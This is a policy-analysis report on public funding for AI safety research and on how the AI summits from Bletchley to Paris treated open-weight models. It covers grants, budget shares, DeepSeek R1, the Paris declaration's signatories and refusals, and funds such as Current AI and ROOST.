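The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5 per cent of the total. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average grant would be £450,000. The winners work in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. One is LawZero, the non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules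 and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and physicists at Stanford are trying to make the outcome of training easier to predict.

Results are only beginning to appear, and seven months after the awards it is too early to judge the whole programme. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, a September 2026 paper on a way of teaching a model good behaviour partway through its training, acknowledges a grant from the project. The British government had promised a second round for summer 2026. UK AISI later wrote on the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

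The institute also has smaller schemes. UK AISI's *Grants* lists 20 projects from a programme announced in Seoul, which covers risks to systems such as hospitals and energy grids. It also lists a Challenge Fund that offers between £50,000 and £200,000 per project.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley also commissioned a shared scientific report, chaired by Bengio, on what AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can manage them. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the latest in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Independent experts write the report and have the final say over its content, with advice from a panel nominated by some 30 governments and several international organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

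The report is a public good in the economic sense, since it is free to access and one government can use it without leaving less for others. This matters most to countries that cannot afford an institute of their own.

The 2026 edition covers both the benefits of open-weight models and the difficulty of preventing their misuse. Its task is to assess the evidence and leave policy to governments, so it does not recommend for or against release, and both sides at a summit can cite it.

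### Safety money beside general AI money

Britain offers the clearest comparison because it announced safety funding as part of a wider AI budget. In June 2025 the government set aside £2 billion for its AI Opportunities Action Plan, including £240 million for the AI Security Institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Up to £500 million of the £2 billion was for a unit to develop Britain's own AI capacity. Canada's 2024 budget promised C$2.4 billion for AI, mostly for compute, with C$50 million over five years for the safety institute.

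| Safety money | General budget | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, £240 million over four years | AI action plan, £2 billion | 240 ÷ 2,000 | 12% |
| UK institute, £240 million over four years | All research funded by the science ministry, £58.5 billion | 240 ÷ 58,500 | 0.4% |
| Canadian institute, C$50 million | AI package in the 2024 budget, C$2.4 billion | 50 ÷ 2,400 | 2.1% |
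| US centre, $10 million in 2026 | NIST's AI work, $55 million | 10 ÷ 55 | 18% |

The American percentage looks high only because NIST is a small part of federal AI spending. The British figure of 12 per cent also depends on what one counts. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, separately plans to spend £1.6 billion on AI between 2026 and 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The institute will receive 15 pence for every pound UKRI plans to spend. Some general money also reaches safety researchers, since UKRI supports the Alignment Project, while part of the institute's budget goes on advising ministers.

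A rising share can coincide with cuts to public research. The White House request would increase the American centre's share of NIST's AI budget to 37 per cent ($27 million of $73 million), but it would cut NIST's total budget by 54 per cent. It would also cut the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American university research, from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion.

### Whether taxpayers should fund safety

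The economic case for public funding is that no company can keep all the benefits of safety research. If a developer publishes a reliable way to detect deception in a model, its competitors can use the method for free. If it keeps the method secret, it protects people only from its own models. An accident may also harm people who never bought the product, so the developer has less reason to prevent it than society does. Governments also have advantages as testers because they hold classified knowledge about weapons and don't lose sales when they publish bad results, but they still depend on voluntary agreements for access to closed models.

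One reply is that companies capture some of the benefit. A bank will not buy an agent that leaks its customers' details, so the developer would have to work on that problem anyway, and a grant may replace money the developer would have spent. The British institute tries to avoid this in its Challenge Fund by asking for research that would not happen without the grant. It is hard to verify whether the research would have happened anyway, but the risk of replacing private money makes basic research a better use of public money than fixing faults in products already on sale.

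Others would require developers to pay for safety research, since they create the risk and profit from the models. The Alignment Project already takes company money, but the companies choose whether to give and how much. Researchers who rely on such support may hesitate to publish findings that would upset the donor. Adan and colleagues see the same danger in free computing credits. A compulsory levy, paid to a public body that chose the projects, would make researchers less dependent on the companies' goodwill. American drug companies already pay fees towards the review of their medicines.

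Critics also complain, for different reasons, that the money is misdirected. Lutnick thought the original American institute had served as cover for regulation. Opponents of the British institute's name change object that bias in hiring or policing already harms people, while some of the dangers the institute studies may never occur. Adan and colleagues are more concerned with who controls the spending, and recommend long-term funding and dedicated compute for African institutions so that they can choose and run their own tests. That would be a reason to spend safety money differently, and probably to spend more of it.

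Open-weight models strengthen the case for public funding. A developer that gives its model away has fewer paying customers to finance safety work after release, and a levy on its sales would raise little. Public test results are useful to everyone who downloads the model, including governments that had no part in making it.

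## Paris, February 2025, where open models entered the summit text

### DeepSeek R1 and who could supply open models

On 20 January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. In *A “DeepSeek Moment”?*, a memo for the French foreign-policy institute IFRI, Pajot (2025) ranked R1 ahead of Meta's Llama 3 as the leading open model and described it as a direct competitor to the best closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek had 143 employees and belonged to a hedge fund. The news cut the value of the American chip company NVIDIA by 17 per cent, or about $600 billion.

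At Bletchley, the debate about open release had centred on American and European companies such as Meta and Mistral. After R1, a government that wanted the most capable model it could run on its own machines had to consider a Chinese one. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China partly to prevent this. According to Pajot, DeepSeek may either have made do with weaker chips or obtained restricted ones through smugglers. Either explanation casts doubt on the export controls, although R1 might have been even better without them.

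The evidence doesn't show that R1 was cheap to build, though many people also took it as proof that a strong model could be. DeepSeek's figure of $6 million left out its data centres, salaries and earlier research. One specialist firm put the necessary investment at $1.6 billion, which Pajot found more plausible. The savings for users were better established. R1 activates only the parts of the model that a question needs, so it takes less computing power to run, and anyone could download it. A country without a large AI industry could therefore use a strong model cheaply.

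R1 was open-weight but not open-source, since DeepSeek did not release the training data or its fine-tuning method. Its answers about Tiananmen, Taiwan and the Uyghurs followed the Chinese government's line. Officials in Australia, Italy, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States moved to ban DeepSeek's app, which sent users' data to China. Running the weights on one's own computer avoids sending data to China, but not the political bias and weak safeguards that researchers found in the model.

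The French hosts had already planned to argue against the dominance of a few companies. According to New America's *DeepSeek’s Disruption*, President Emmanuel Macron wanted "AI biodiversity", with more developers like Mistral, and his summit envoy, Anne Bouverot, warned against AI being "captured by a few predators". R1 helped their case by showing that a newcomer could catch up, but DeepSeek was not European. Kritik Bakis' *The 15 days that upended Macron’s vision for European AI* (2025) describes a French technology industry shaken by both DeepSeek and Stargate, the data-centre project President Trump announced in January.

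### The clause on open models

France and India chaired the summit together on 10 and 11 February. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, it drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had limited Bletchley to 100 people. Governments endorsed a two-page *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, which the Prime Minister of Canada published in full with a list of signatories.

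The Paris declaration mentions open models once, in its first paragraph. The signatories say their actions rest on three principles: science, solutions and policy standards. After "solutions" they add "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks". No earlier declaration in the summit series had mentioned open models, and this one presented them as a way to solve problems. The chair's summary at Bletchley had listed them as a topic for later discussion, with arguments on both sides.

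The qualifier is awkward in English. The French translation in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) is clearer, referring to open models that respect national frameworks ("respectant les cadres nationaux"). The statement does not define "frameworks", but the word is broad enough to cover laws and policies. The EU can therefore apply its AI Act to a powerful open model, and China can hold its developers to its rules on political content. A government could also prohibit the release of dangerous weights or keep DeepSeek out of its public offices without contradicting the clause.

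This made the clause easy to sign. The signatories do not say that national rules should favour openness or that countries should accept models approved elsewhere. They describe what their actions "are grounded in" but do not promise to do anything. They also do not define "open", so the term fits both R1 and a model released with all its code and data.

The word "open" has other meanings elsewhere in the text. One of the six priorities is to ensure that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". Press reports quoted this as the statement's main point, but the French version has "ouverte à tous" (open to everyone), which is about access, so a company could meet that goal by offering a cheap subscription to a closed model.

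Officials had settled the clause before the leaders arrived. It appears, with its qualifier, in a draft dated 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The only substantive change after that date replaced a statement that the participants had "worked towards a mapping" of existing areas of AI governance with one in which they merely take note of discussions in international forums.

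### Public-interest AI, the digital divide and safety

The statement gives more space to public-interest AI, meaning AI built or funded for public benefit and not mainly for profit. Founding members "have launched" a public-interest AI platform and incubator, which is to support "digital public goods" and projects in areas such as data, model development, auditing and compute. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) names nine of these members in a footnote: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia.

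This passage may matter more for open models than the clause that names them, because UN members had counted open AI models among digital public goods in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. A body that funds such goods can therefore fund open models. But the statement includes no funding amount, and the other signatories only record that the founders have launched an initiative. Current AI, the partnership set up in Paris to fund this kind of work, raised its money separately.

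The signatories stress the "need and urgency" of narrowing digital inequalities and helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. They also want to avoid market concentration. They set no target or date for either aim and do not specify who should pay. Open models could serve both aims, since they give poorer countries something to build on and customers an alternative to the largest suppliers, but the signatories do not make that connection.

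In a short paragraph on safety, the signatories accept that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments that companies made there. They also promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", such as disinformation, and to continue work on transparency.

The Paris declaration does not mention frontier models, cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. At Bletchley, governments had named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. The Paris text also omits the AI safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition had come out less than two weeks earlier. It was the first summit declaration to favour open models, but it does not address the main objection to them, that developers cannot withdraw weights once they are published.

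### Who signed

The Canadian list of signatories has 58 countries, counting the Vatican, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The countries include China, India, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, Brazil, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. China returned as a signatory after signing neither of the Seoul texts.

Other published totals vary because some lists mix governments with organisations. Digital Watch's list includes the OECD, the consumer group BEUC and the research institute Inria. It also repeats Estonia and leaves out Cambodia.

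The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, which had all signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the list of signatories.

Chinese officials used the summit to promote open models. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, speaking for President Xi Jinping, said that China wanted to help set global rules for AI, and Chinese officials criticised Western limits on access to the technology. Fortune (2025) reported China's argument that open-source AI would benefit everyone and critics' view that it was a way to spread Chinese influence. Both could be true, because a free model helps its users and also makes them more familiar with its maker's technology.

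Fu Ying, a former Chinese official now at Tsinghua University, argued in an exchange with Yoshua Bengio that open models such as DeepSeek's can be easier to regulate. Bengio replied that they can also be easier to exploit, though he accepted that outsiders can spot problems in them more easily than in OpenAI's closed models, according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*. Their disagreement was similar to the one at Bletchley, except that a Chinese speaker now argued for openness, using a Chinese model as the example.

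### The American refusal and Vance's speech

The American government declined to give an official reason for refusing to sign, the Law Gazette reported. According to The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit*, the United States had reportedly raised concerns about the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI". CSIS also mentions reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to diversity and the environment. These accounts are second-hand, but they fit the declaration, which has "inclusive" and "sustainable" in its title and relies on the United Nations for much of its governance. They also fit the American position a year later in New Delhi, where the US delegation openly rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*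 (2026). None of the accounts suggests that the United States objected to the clause on open models.

Vice President JD Vance's speech on 11 February is the closest thing to an explanation from the US government itself, although he never mentioned the statement. The transcript is in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He told the audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Near the end he added that this did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window".

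He did not use the words "open source" or "open-weight", but two of his arguments bear on open models, with different implications. The first was that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit incumbents, the companies that already lead the market. He said the people calling for the most aggressive regulation very often had an advantage to protect, and that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask whom the rules would benefit. He promised equal treatment for "big tech, little tech" and other developers. Yann LeCun of Meta had made much the same argument about incumbents before Bletchley, in defence of open research.

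The same objection applies here, since many supporters of safety rules had no market position to protect. The argument also does little to explain the refusal, because the Paris statement proposes no safety regulation and its position against market concentration matches Vance's.

In his second argument, he compared AI to the cheap cameras and 5G equipment that authoritarian governments had subsidised and exported, and warned that partnering with such governments meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China or DeepSeek, but DW connected the warning to DeepSeek's free model. The comparison fits DeepSeek's app, which depends on the company's servers, better than it fits the model's weights. A telephone company needs its supplier for repairs and updates, but someone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them without the developer. The weights could still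 contain biases or weaknesses that are hard to find.

Vance also promised to protect American AI from theft and to "close pathways" that could give adversaries dangerous capabilities. Publishing the weights of a frontier model would open such a pathway. He did not explain how his government would choose between closing these pathways and his support for smaller developers, many of whom build on open models.

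Reactions to Vance's speech depended on what people thought of regulation. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised it in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a rejection of European-style caution. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more guarded. In *Emergency blog post*, he inferred that Vance would accept only very light safety rules, if any, but welcomed the promise to protect American models from theft.

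### The British refusal

The science minister, Patrick Vallance, gave the British government's reasons in a written answer to the House of Lords on 26 February. He said that Britain agreed with much of the declaration, but that the declaration lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Five months later, a letter to another peer from the minister Twycross (2025) gave the same two reasons in almost the same words.

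Both complaints describe the text accurately. The statement does not mention national security, and its opening note limits it to civil uses of AI. The signatories reaffirm their commitment to the planned UN dialogue and scientific panel without explaining what either should achieve. The one late change made the text on governance vaguer, replacing mapping AI governance with taking note of discussions about it.

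It is less clear why Britain could not sign and ask for more, as governments often do. The official reasons concern what the text left out, but on the day of the refusal the minister responsible for AI spoke of "areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*, 2025). In April, the Liberal Democrat peer Susan Kramer asked which words the government had wanted to remove, and Vallance offered to write to her with the details (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, also found it hard to identify what the government disagreed with.

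Some observers suspected that Britain was following the United States. A Downing Street spokesperson denied it in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*: "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest." Britain also signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it probably did not share the reported American objection to environmental language. The trade body UKAI nevertheless welcomed the refusal, partly because it would help British companies work with American partners. The fact-checking charity Full Fact thought the refusal put Britain's reputation for safe and trustworthy AI at risk. Neither the British ministers nor their critics mentioned the clause on open models.

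### What companies wanted

Hugging Face is the only AI company on Digital Watch's list of signatories. The list does not include Mistral, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, although some of them took public positions around the time of the summit.

Mistral stood to gain the most from the French approach because it published open weights and Macron was promoting it as a European alternative to the American companies. Meta advertised its Llama models during the summit as "available to all, not just the few". Both companies could quote the summit statement, but it did not protect them from laws that might restrict their releases.

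OpenAI and Google focused on DeepSeek. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that developers could still get predictable gains by spending more on larger models. OpenAI was also reviewing allegations that DeepSeek had used its models for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, admired DeepSeek's engineering but thought people had exaggerated how cheap it was. Pajot expected the large American companies to adopt DeepSeek's techniques and suffer only minor setbacks.

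Anthropic was the most critical of the summit itself, calling it a "missed opportunity". It wanted the next summit to address democracies' lead over authoritarian countries, the security risks of advanced AI, and the effects on jobs. It also asked governments to enforce transparency about the safety plans that companies had promised in Seoul, and to support outside testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Paris statement contains neither measure. Both would apply to open and closed models, and Anthropic's statement did not mention open models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said he had "never advocated" a ban on them, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

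### Whether safety lost and openness won

Paris dismayed many civil society groups that had welcomed Bletchley. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, urged countries not to sign the statement because it found the text vague and unambitious. CSIS concluded that AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. Experts still discussed safety at some of the roughly 100 side events, where Bengio often spoke. Many companies had published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, but none presented its framework at the summit, preferring to show new products.

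The Paris statement mentions safety and praises the earlier summits. But as critics pointed out, it makes no new commitment on severe risks. The summit series still had its network of safety institutes and its scientific report, neither of which depended on the statement.

Other participants thought openness had gained ground. Bouverot spoke of an "AI commons", and Vilas Dhar, who heads a philanthropic foundation, called for shared resources and open innovation, according to The Innovator. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised that Europe would "embrace the power of open source". Supporters could also point to the launch of Current AI, which made open-source principles central to its work.

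Most of the evidence for this reading comes from outside the statement. In the Global Digital Compact, governments had already committed at the United Nations to develop and share safe and secure open models. The Paris signatories acknowledged the Compact but did not repeat that commitment. They made open models a focus of their work, subject to each country's rules, and dropped the condition that the models be safe. Supporters of openness won recognition in the summit series, but the promise was weaker than the one in the Compact.

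Some European officials were disappointed enough with the results to consider asking for an end to the summits. They told CSIS they would rather focus on existing work, including the UN scientific panel. India was still expected to host the next summit.

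## The money pledged in Paris and what became of it

Governments, companies and foundations announced large sums around the Paris summit, though the summit's statement did not commit anyone to spend money. The largest sums were mostly private investment in data centres, and the smaller ones were grants for open tools and data.

| Announcement | Headline sum | Who pays | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
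| InvestAI | €200 billion | Companies and investors for three-quarters, EU programmes and their partners for the rest | AI investment across the EU, including very large computing sites |
| French investment total | €109 billion | Mostly foreign investors and companies | Data centres in France |
| Current AI | $400 million | France, foundations and technology companies | Open datasets, tools and audits |
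| ROOST | $27 million | Foundations and technology companies | Free software for online safety |
| Paris Charter | None | Nobody | Shared principles and a promise to identify contributions |

### Current AI

Current AI is a non-profit that funds public-interest AI. It launched on 11 February 2025 with $400 million from the French government, foundations and companies, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025). Its founder, Martin Tisné, was France's envoy for public-interest AI at the summit. The organisation hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years, as Kahn reported in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025).

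France contributed €100 million, according to Stanciuc's *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (2026). That was about $103 million at the time of the launch, or 26 per cent of the total. The launch release also credits "other leading governments" but gives no amounts, so the public share may be higher. It does not separate new money from existing budgets. The other core partners are Google, Salesforce, the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations, and the AI Collaborative, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy.

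Google is therefore funding an organisation that wants to offer the public an alternative to models like Google's. Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, says the backers are funders, not investors, and Stanciuc notes they do not seek a return. They may still benefit, because Google, for example, can train on an open dataset like anyone else.

Current AI wants to use the money to open up datasets in fields such as health, education and the media, to support open-source tools, and to pay for audits of AI systems. Kahn reports that Tisné also wanted to fund small models for particular tasks, which cost less to run and are easier for their developers to check for bias.

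At the launch, Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital compared Current AI favourably with the many committees and think tanks that discuss AI ethics. "It's got a mandate, it's got funding," he told Computer Weekly (*AI Action Summit: Two major AI initiatives launched*, 2025). But in July 2026, 17 months later, Stanciuc wrote that the organisation had "just started spending". Total commitments were above $400 million, much the same as at the launch. Reaching its $2.5 billion goal at a steady pace would have required about $700 million by then. Current AI never promised a steady pace, but it will need to raise money much faster to reach its goal.

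Current AI released its first product at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI*, it is an open-source device for using AI locally in several languages, developed with Bhashini, the Indian government's language-technology programme. The device is a small result beside the $400 million, but it is a working example of what the fund is for, since companies have little reason to serve languages whose speakers cannot pay much.

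### Which governments back it

Published lists of the governments behind Current AI differ. Its launch release names nine country partners. The Paris statement also names nine founding members of a public-interest AI platform, but with India in place of Switzerland. Computer Weekly gave the number of governments backing Current AI as nine but listed ten.

The ten are the governments that endorsed *The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025), which came out on the same day. Comparing the three documents accounts for the difference:

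| Government | Current AI's partners | Paris Charter | Platform in the Paris statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India | No | Yes | Yes |
| Switzerland | Yes | Yes | No |

Current AI had nine government partners at its launch. India was not one of them, although it supported the wider initiative and later worked with Current AI on the device. The partners did not necessarily all provide funding. The release lists France both as a core partner, alongside the foundations and companies, and as a country partner. It lists the other eight governments only as country partners, and "committed to supporting the partnership" could mean political support, access to data or money.

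### The Paris Charter

The Charter provides no funding. Its endorsers agreed to identify their contributions and settle on shared objectives "in select areas of collaboration" by 30 June 2025. The deadline makes this promise firmer than most in the Paris statement. However, the governments did not promise to publish what they would contribute, so outsiders have little to check. A country could have met the deadline by offering a dataset, a few officials' time or something of little value.

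The Charter matters mainly for its argument about what public-interest AI lacks. Its endorsers wrote that the main bottleneck was high-quality data with proper rules for its use, not, as people had assumed, a shortage of affordable compute. They also observed that openness in AI depended largely on a few companies' decisions to "partly open" their models, so they wanted standards, tools and good practice that would let others develop open models too. A company that publishes weights for commercial reasons can stop when those reasons change, as Meta did for a time in 2026.

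### ROOST

The non-profit ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) also launched at the summit. It began with $27 million for its first four years from foundations and companies, including Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox. In New Delhi, Tisné described it as part of Current AI, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). Adding the two budgets may therefore count some money twice.

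ROOST gives online services free software for finding and reviewing harmful material, such as images of child sexual abuse. Large platforms build their own systems for this, but small forums and game companies often cannot. Two of ROOST's first tools, Osprey and Coop, came from existing products. Osprey, which Discord developed, lets a service write rules for detecting abuse and act on the results. Coop gives human moderators a place to review reported material. ROOST also worked with OpenAI on open-weight models that OpenAI released in October 2025. These models classify content according to a policy the user writes.

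ROOST produced usable tools faster than Current AI, partly because it could start from software that companies had already written. But it works on a different kind of safety from the one governments discussed at Bletchley. Platforms can install its tools to protect their users, but the tools don't stop someone from removing a downloaded model's safeguards.

### InvestAI and the European computing sites

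European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI in Paris as a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion. A group of companies and investors had already pledged €150 billion, and the EU would "top up" this sum with €50 billion. The calculation below separates the private money from the rest:

- Private pledges: €150 billion ÷ €200 billion = 75 per cent.
- EU top-up: €50 billion ÷ €200 billion = 25 per cent.
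- Fund for large computing sites, within the top-up: €20 billion ÷ €200 billion = 10 per cent.

The 25 per cent includes some private money. The Commission designed the €20 billion fund to attract private investors by having the EU budget take on some of their risk, and it expected them to cover about two-thirds of the cost of the sites. If taxpayers paid the remaining third of €20 billion, they would contribute about €6.7 billion, or 3 per cent of the headline total. The EU's first contributions were to come from existing programmes, such as Horizon Europe, its main research fund. That money was already in the EU budget, and spending it on chips would leave less for other research.

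The fund is for "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips for training very large models. The Commission initially wanted four. The EU also has smaller "AI factories", which give researchers and companies access to public supercomputers. The Commission had chosen 19 AI factories by October 2025, but the first seven were not a result of the Paris summit because it chose them in December 2024, before the summit took place.

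By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest in gigafactories, covering 60 sites in 16 countries. This suggested strong demand, but an expression of interest is easy to submit and does not show that a bidder has found the money, electricity or customers. The Commission intended to open the formal competition by the end of 2025, but EU governments did not adopt the necessary legal changes until January 2026. A year after von der Leyen's announcement, the Commission had not selected a site.

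### The €109 billion for France

President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI on the eve of the summit, and compared it to America's Stargate project. Most of this was private or foreign money for data centres. The United Arab Emirates accounted for between €30 billion and €50 billion, and the Canadian investment company Brookfield for €20 billion. Some of the Emirati money is public because it comes from state-backed investors, but French taxpayers do not provide it. The French government mainly offered suitable land, faster permits and connections to a grid with plenty of nuclear power.

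The total covers several years and depends on investors going ahead. In May 2025, the Emirati fund MGX, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, Mistral and NVIDIA announced one large project, a campus near Paris. They planned to start building it in the second half of 2026 and open it in 2028. Bpifrance's involvement means that the project includes some French public money, but as an investment that could earn a return, unlike the grant to Current AI.

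Adding the French total to InvestAI's €200 billion could count some money twice, because an investment in a French data centre could be included in both.

### Current AI beside the American companies

Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined total of nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure that year. If they spent it at an even rate, they would spend as much as Current AI's $400 million in about five hours, and as much as its five-year target of $2.5 billion in a little over 31 hours.

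A fund of this size cannot compete with the companies in building data centres, but it can pay for useful work such as recording speech in a neglected language or maintaining a small piece of software. Such work costs far less than training a frontier model, and many people can use the result. But the fund's size limits Bdeir's ambition of a "public option" available to everyone for free. Extra copies of a dataset cost little, while every answer from a hosted model uses electricity and chips that someone would have to keep paying for.

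### What public money should buy

The French government took both sides of this argument in the same week, promoting €109 billion of data centres and endorsing a charter that identified data as the main bottleneck. The two positions are compatible if private investors pay for the data centres and public money goes to things the market neglects. But the EU planned to spend public money on computing sites as well, and governments elsewhere wanted to own compute for reasons that have little to do with its price.

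Tisné explained his objection in New Delhi. He accepted that compute was critical but feared that countries would build data centres and leave them largely idle. He said some were already "white elephants" running nowhere near full capacity. A country also needs data in its own languages and models that suit local conditions, or it will have little to run on the machines. He called the lack of progress in sharing personal data while protecting privacy "a complete tragedy".

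He also wanted more money for open-source software. Large companies support the best-known projects because they use them, he said, but many of the smaller components these projects depend on rely on a few volunteers working at night. A government that builds on open models depends on these volunteers too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) adds a reason to fund data. Developers are releasing weights without public help, but not what others would need to rebuild the models. None of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla examined included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

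Tisné runs a fund that pays for data and open tools, so his priorities are not surprising. Shikoh Gitau, who heads a Kenyan AI company, reached a similar view from experience. She said that while working for the African Development Bank, she had seen computers that nobody had switched on three years after they were bought. She expected the same to happen to AI chips in countries without the electricity, staff, data or practical uses for them. She advised African governments to prepare these first and then work out how much compute they needed.

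Gitau has tried to measure that need. She estimates that Africa requires 2.5 million GPU-hours a year for training and research, and has only 5 per cent of it. A GPU is the main type of chip for AI, and a GPU-hour is one such chip running for an hour. Her estimate is surprisingly small:

- 2.5 million GPU-hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year = about 285 chips running continuously.
- 2.5 million GPU-hours ÷ 100,000 chips = 25 hours of a single European gigafactory.

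Gitau mentioned that the African technology company Cassava planned to install 2,000 GPUs. At full use, these would supply 17.5 million GPU-hours a year, seven times her estimate. This suggests that access, price and a lack of trained users may be bigger obstacles than the number of chips. But her estimate is probably too low for long-term needs, because a popular service for millions of people would need far more. Gitau herself suggested that Kenya might want a 200-megawatt site, which could hold many thousands of chips.

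Governments reply that money spent only on data and software leaves them dependent on whoever owns the machines. Saurabh Garg, the senior Indian official who led the New Delhi summit's working group on access to AI resources, said that most countries wanted "agency in AI" as well as access. His group saw compute as the main barrier, and India was building up its own public supply. George Williamson, the head of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, argued in October 2026 that Britain needed its own AI because foreign systems could be cut off (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*). He was not speaking for the government, but this concern is a common argument for AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to choose, run and control the AI it depends on.

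Open weights address part of this concern because nobody can withdraw them once they are released, but a government still needs somewhere to run the model. If it rents machines from a foreign cloud company, that company can close the account. A government may therefore want spare capacity for an emergency, much as it keeps fuel reserves, so low average use does not prove waste.

Buying a data centre does not remove the dependence either. The most advanced chips usually come from one American company, NVIDIA, and need replacing after a few years. A site in France may belong to investors in Abu Dhabi or Toronto. Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, one of Current AI's funders, rejected the idea that owning "pieces of silicon" would in itself improve people's lives. He told the same New Delhi panel that technology executives sometimes had no good answer when he asked who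 would benefit from their new data centres in India.

Governments can also secure compute without each building a large site. Shaun Seow of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance, a network of donors, proposed that organisations pool their demand to negotiate lower prices from cloud companies. He saw limits to sharing machines across borders, because some countries require data to stay in the country and signals between India and Indonesia take 50 to 100 milliseconds. That delay matters for a live conversation but much less for training a model, which can take weeks. Garg thought smaller, specialised models might reduce the need for compute.

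Switzerland combined the two kinds of spending in Apertus. The public supercomputer used to train the model also serves other scientists, so its use doesn't depend on a single AI project. People who will never have access to the machine can still use the published weights, data and code. A country that lacks such a machine, or enough researchers to use one, would get more from Gitau's approach of training people and preparing data first, while renting compute from more than one supplier.

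## July 2025, when Washington and Beijing each endorsed open models

At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the statement with the clause on open models and the United States did not. Within six months, both governments had endorsed open models in their own plans. The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, and China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan three days later at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

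The American plan is mainly a list of tasks for federal agencies. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the science adviser Michael Kratsios, the president's AI adviser David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote the 23-page plan. The Chinese plan is a 13-point appeal to the whole world. Many of its sentences begin "We need to", without specifying who should act.

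### What the plans propose

AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text of the American plan as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the official English version of the Chinese plan as *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025).

| Subject | American plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Open models | The government should "create a supportive environment for open models" | Countries should "build cross-border open-source communities" |
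| Research funding | Agencies should invest in basic AI research and automated laboratories | Countries should "increase investment in technological research and development" |
| Compute | A "healthy financial market for compute" and better access for researchers | "Construction and sharing of intelligent infrastructure" |
| Data | The world's largest and best scientific datasets for AI | A possible "global mechanism/platform for data sharing" |
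| Safety research | A programme on understanding and controlling models, and tests for security risks | Risk tests, shared information about threats, and more transparent AI |

Neither government attached a sum of money to these proposals.

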